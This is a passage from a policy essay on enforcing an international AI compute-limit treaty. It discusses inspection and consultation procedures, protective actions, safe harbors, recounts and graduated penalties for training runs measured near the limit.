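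The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed provisions, and several of them resolve doubt against the developer. The technical body would count a run's operations both as performed and as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, and use the higher total. If inspectors cannot be sure that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also assumes that any unauthorized development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to destroy humanity.

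That assumption matters because a government may, as a last resort, take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centers. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies governments must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the treaty doesn't specify how probable a breach must be for the evidence to count as "credible". One government might think that an 86% chance of a breach is enough, while another might think that a reading below 1.20 *L* proves nothing. A treaty that authorizes force should settle this for runs just above the limit.

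For less urgent cases, the draft has a consultation procedure. A government asked about a possible breach must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is based, allows up to ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the other government can take the matter to an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council can also order inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any country.

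If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. The list is open-ended but does not mention deleting the model, the most obvious remedy for a single run at 1.12 *L*. A government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the technical body approves.

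The burden of proof shifts when a run begins. Before it starts, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, so either country can block it. Once it has started, the council needs consensus to act. If a finding of breach also requires consensus, neither the United States nor China could be found in breach without its own consent. Each would therefore have much more power to prevent the other's borderline runs than to punish them, and a reason to settle doubts about the planned total in advance.

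Other proposals specify less. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their comparison does not cover what should trigger a response to a violation or how governments should resolve disputes. Finke describes two kinds of enforcement in the literature: ordinary pressure such as sanctions, and a system in which governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. *Local detours on a narrow path* reports that the penalties Miotti and colleagues propose for companies range from shutting down a run to dissolving the company and auctioning its assets. That range could suit breaches of different sizes, but only if the treaty specifies which penalty applies to which breach.

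### Softening the cliff

A treaty could offer a safe harbor to developers that count their compute by an approved method and keep logs that inspectors can check. Suppose the logs record 0.97 *L* of training and 0.15 *L* of unrelated work on the same chips. Inspectors could rerun samples of both, and if the results matched, they would accept the developer's total of 0.97 *L* instead of their own 1.12 *L*. Scher and Thiergart describe the general aim as showing that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

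This would give developers a strong reason to adopt better counting methods. They would probably also train right up to the edge of the safe harbor, as lobbyists do in Morse's example of the $10 meal. If the approved method missed 5% of the operations, many developers would train at about 1.05 *L*. The treaty could set the safe harbor slightly below the limit, at perhaps 0.95 *L*, and let developers that finish between 0.95 *L* and *L* prove their compliance in other ways.

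Another option is to pause while inspectors count again. Repeating the first method would help little. If a second, independent count with the same uncertainty also gave 1.12 *L*, the chance of a breach would rise only from 86% to about 94%, still too low for a finding at 95% confidence. A more accurate count, with *u* at 3%, would help far more. Inspectors could then find a breach at 1.05 *L* or more and clear the run at 0.95 *L* or less, which would settle about four in five cases like this one. The treaty would still need a default rule for the rest.

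The cost depends on what inspectors pause. Baker and colleagues consider switching off a country's computing clusters an emergency measure, because it could be very expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, two idle weeks for 10,000 H100s would cost about $6.7 million. Locking away the finished model and letting the chips do other work would be much cheaper, provided inspectors can make sure nobody keeps a copy. The developer should have a right to the second count, since the old sulphur procedure worked unevenly when authorities treated the second laboratory as optional. The developer should also pay at least part of the cost. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense of a focused investigation encourages the inspected party to keep its affairs in order.

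The built-in chip quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could prevent some of these disputes. A developer close to its quota would have to ask an outside body for a larger one before continuing, so a miscount would lead to a request instead of an accusation. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a firmware version could be ready within a year but would offer low security. They also expect that developers could get around stronger hardware caps by splitting a task.

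Graduated penalties would reduce the difference in consequences between a reading of 1.19 *L* and one of 1.21 *L*. With *u* at 10%, a reading between *L* and 1.20 *L* could lead to a second count, one between 1.20 *L* and 1.45 *L* to limited penalties, and one above 1.45 *L*, where confidence in a breach reaches 99.9%, to the full penalty. The partial penalties that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence would deter developers that hope to benefit from doubt, but would also mean knowingly punishing some that had complied. Small penalties for small breaches also remove the incentive to leave a margin, as Craswell and Calfee pointed out. A rich company might accept a limited penalty in exchange for a slightly larger model. The penalty for a proven breach should therefore always include losing the model, and only the additional sanctions should vary with the size of the breach.

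Finally, a developer could lose the benefit of the doubt if it meant to exceed the limit or kept coming close to it. US securities rules already treat deliberate small errors more harshly than honest ones. For AI training, the estimate a developer files before a run would be useful evidence of intent. A developer that planned for 0.9 *L* and overshot has a better excuse than one whose internal documents show a target of 1.1 *L*.

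Inspectors can prove that a developer repeatedly exceeded the limit more easily than they can prove intent. If three runs by the same developer each have a reading of 1.12 *L* and the errors are independent, inspectors can be about 97% confident that the average run was over the limit, although no single reading proves a breach. But a systematic error could explain all three readings, so inspectors should calibrate their method before they treat repeated high readings as a pattern of cheating.
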